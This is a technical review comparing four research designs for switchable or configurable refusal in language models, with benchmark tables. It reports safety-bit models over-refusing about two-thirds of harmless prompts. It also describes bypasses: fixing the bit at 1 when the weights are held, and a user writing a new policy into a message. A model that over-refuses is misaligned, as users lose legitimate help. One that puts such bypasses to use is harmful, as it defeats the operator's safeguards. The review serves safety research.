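In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) built a model with a single switch, called the safety bit. The model answers when the bit is 1 and refuses when it is 0. They object to separate probes because a safety judgement made outside the process that writes the text "can be independently bypassed or removed".

One design splits Llama-3.2-1B into a lower and an upper half and puts a small network between them. This network reads the lower half's activations for the whole prompt and sets a control bit. While writing the reply, the upper half reads this bit and some random bits that vary the wording.

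Training had two stages. First, the researchers trained the small network to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, using 36,000 examples and keeping the rest of the model frozen. Then they trained the upper half with LoRA on 9,000 ordinary prompts. Each prompt appeared twice, once with a helpful answer and the bit set to 1, and once with a refusal and the bit set to 0. Because the prompt was identical, the upper half could predict the right reply only by using the bit.

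They tested the result on XSTest, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming.

| Setting | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit fixed at 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit fixed at 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Bit set by the model | 32.8% | 99.5% |

The switch works almost perfectly, but the classifier that operates it is less reliable. Without outside control, the model refused about two-thirds of the harmless prompts, including "How can I kill a Python process?"

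This over-refusal also makes the jailbreak results hard to interpret, because a model that refuses anything alarming would do well on a test made up of harmful questions. Across three sets of such questions and four ways of asking them, the average success rate of attacks fell from 24.1% to 2.2%. The abstract gives a rate of 0 to 0.7%, but one attack succeeded 18.6% to 20.4% of the time on one set of questions. The design also reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 36.1% to 24.0%.

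The objection to probes also applies to the bit when someone holds the weights. That person can fix the bit at 1 without any training, which leaves the model refusing slightly fewer harmful prompts than the original Llama did. Deleting the small network might damage the model, because the upper half now depends on it, but an attacker doesn't need to delete it. Feng and colleagues accept that fixing the bit bypasses safety, but reply that this requires access to the model's internals and that a company could restrict who may set the bit. Both points apply equally to a separate probe on a company's own servers, which a user can't remove either.

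The objection also overstates the difference between the two designs. The small network learned its task on a frozen model, just as a probe does, and a prompt that it misclassifies gets through in the same way. Safe Transformer adds an upper half trained to follow that network's classification.

### Written safety settings

In *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues trained models to follow policies that a single bit cannot express, such as "violence is fine, but no severed limbs". They call these policies safety configs. A config is ordinary text in the system prompt, the part of the input that the operator writes. In one example, a game developer allows graphic fights, and in another, a publisher in the Arab world forbids alcohol.

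An organisation's safety expert would write the config, and the model's provider would review it. End users would get the model with the config already in place. They would not be allowed to write their own, because the model has learned to permit whatever the config permits.

To create training data, the researchers sorted risky prompts into eight categories. Each config either allows or forbids each category, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Wording each combination ten ways gives 2,560 configs, and one model learns to handle all of them.

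The researchers then use a scoring rule to pick the better of two replies under a given config. The rule adds a small penalty for each permitted risk in the reply, a medium one for failing to answer, and a large one for each forbidden risk. Suppose these penalties are 0.1, 1 and 3 (invented numbers), and a user asks for a battle scene. If the config permits violence, the scene gets a penalty of 0.1 and a refusal gets 1, so the scene is better. If the config forbids violence, the scene gets 3, so the refusal is better. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 122,000 pairs of better and worse replies.

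They left weapons, drugs and sexual content out of training to test new configs. The main score multiplies each reply's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if the reply obeys the config and −1 if it does not, then averages the results. A refusal counts as zero.

| System | Familiar configs: score | Helpful, safe | Helpful, unsafe | New configs: score | Helpful, safe | Helpful, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
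| Llama with the config in its prompt | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| A less cautious Llama with a perfect filter | 0.306 | 38.3% | 0% | 0.230 | 28.5% | 0% |
| Llama trained to follow configs | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Both the trained and untrained models did worse on new configs than on familiar ones. The benefit of training was 0.226 on familiar configs and 0.202 on new ones, so about 90% of it carried over. Average performance on four tests of general ability fell by only 0.9 points.

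The second row is a comparison with an external controller. Its filter was the same GPT-4o judge that graded the test, so it made no mistakes by the test's standard. The trained model still scored higher because it gave many more helpful answers, but it also violated the config in 5% to 8% of cases. In the scoring, one unsafe answer cancels one safe answer of equal helpfulness. If an unsafe answer cancelled more than about 2.6 safe ones, the external controller would score higher on familiar configs. On new configs, the threshold is about 1.8. An answer that explains how to make a weapon should count for far more than either.

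Real filters make mistakes. When the less cautious Llama filtered its own replies, 16.1% were still helpful but unsafe on familiar configs. A developer can also use a filter with the trained model. If that filter were perfect, 52.0% of replies would be helpful and safe, and none would be unsafe.

Human raters got similar results on 200 prompts for five realistic configurations. They judged 77% of the trained model's replies helpful and safe, and 8% helpful but unsafe.

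The model reads a config in the same input as the user's messages, an arrangement Castillo and colleagues wanted to avoid. Zhang and colleagues warn that a user might try to change the policy by writing a new one into a message. They suggest training the model further to prioritise the operator's instructions.

### Control tokens on a frozen model

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written policy with a few learned vectors for each forbidden category. The software puts these vectors in front of the user's prompt as control tokens, much as DGLM gives its language model soft tokens. Training changes only the vectors, not the core model's weights, so MOSAIC is still an external controller even though it works through the prompt. With five tokens per category, Llama-3.1-8B needs about 20,500 trained numbers per category.

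The tests covered addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, topics that a service for children might block but ordinary chat models will discuss. For requests in an active category, the tokens learned to produce a refusal. For all other requests, training penalised the KL divergence from the core model's original predictions. The table shows how often the model refused requests it should have refused, and how often it refused others.

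| Control on Llama-3.1-8B | One category: forbidden | One category: permitted | Four categories: forbidden | Four categories: permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 76.7% | 10.2% | 44.5% | 13.9% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 99.4% | 7.3% | 98.9% | 6.1% |
| MOSAIC, five tokens per category | 99.8% | 4.3% | 100% | 1.8% |

These figures are excellent, but they come from a test set of only 600 requests, all on easily recognised topics and none of them jailbreaks. Prompting on Qwen also looked effective until Castillo and colleagues tested it with attacks.

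The experiment on combining tokens is relevant to separate controllers in general. When Peng and colleagues trained each category's tokens alone and then used them together, the model refused only about half of the forbidden requests with two categories active, and about a third with three. That is roughly what would happen if one set of tokens suppressed the others. Training on combinations fixed the problem but made the controllers less independent. To keep the work from growing with the number of combinations, the team gave each combination size a fixed share of the training examples.

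Peng and colleagues started with two categories and later added one or two more without changing the existing tokens. The model still refused over 99% of forbidden requests. Refusals of permitted requests stayed between 2.1% and 4.2% across two core models.

### Attributes that nobody foresaw

None of the four designs needs a separate fine-tuned model for every combination of attributes. They differ in how much training they need up front and in what a developer has to do to meet a new requirement.

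| Design | Training needed first | Needed for a new attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle | The whole model, from the start | Examples or a one-sentence description |
| Safe Transformer | New layers and an update to the upper half | Another bit and paired training data |
| Controllable Safety Alignment | Fine-tuning of the core model | A written policy |
| MOSAIC | Control tokens only | Example requests and new tokens |

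A written policy is the quickest of these to revise, quicker even than retraining a classifier. A company could also give a trusted customer a more permissive policy instead of switching off some safeguards. But the policy only instructs the model, and nothing in the design checks whether the reply follows it.

Mancelle takes the most compute of any design to start or replace. Labelling its training text took 5% to 10% of the total compute, a share kept that low only by reusing the same labels nearly ten times. Without that reuse, labelling would take about half as much compute as pretraining. A developer who wanted the channel in a new core model would have to pretrain that model with it, whereas an external filter that reads text could move to the new model unchanged.

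Mancelle's results on 100 new concepts are good evidence that a fixed set of features can express things its designers did not list. But the researchers reduced 65,536 features to 844 and chose those that best covered educational web pages. Like DGLM's embeddings, the merged features may not separate a warning about a poison from instructions for making it. If they don't, no setting of the channel can permit one and forbid the other. Adding a finer distinction would require changing the encoder's vocabulary and training the model to use it.

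The new configs in the safety test were also new only in the sense that the fine-tuning hadn't included them. Llama's pre-training had already covered weapons, drugs and sex, and its original alignment training very probably had too. Zhang and colleagues' "Other Harms" category, which collects rare problems that fit nowhere else, may be a better guide to unforeseen risks. Their trained model produced forbidden content from this category more often than from any other.
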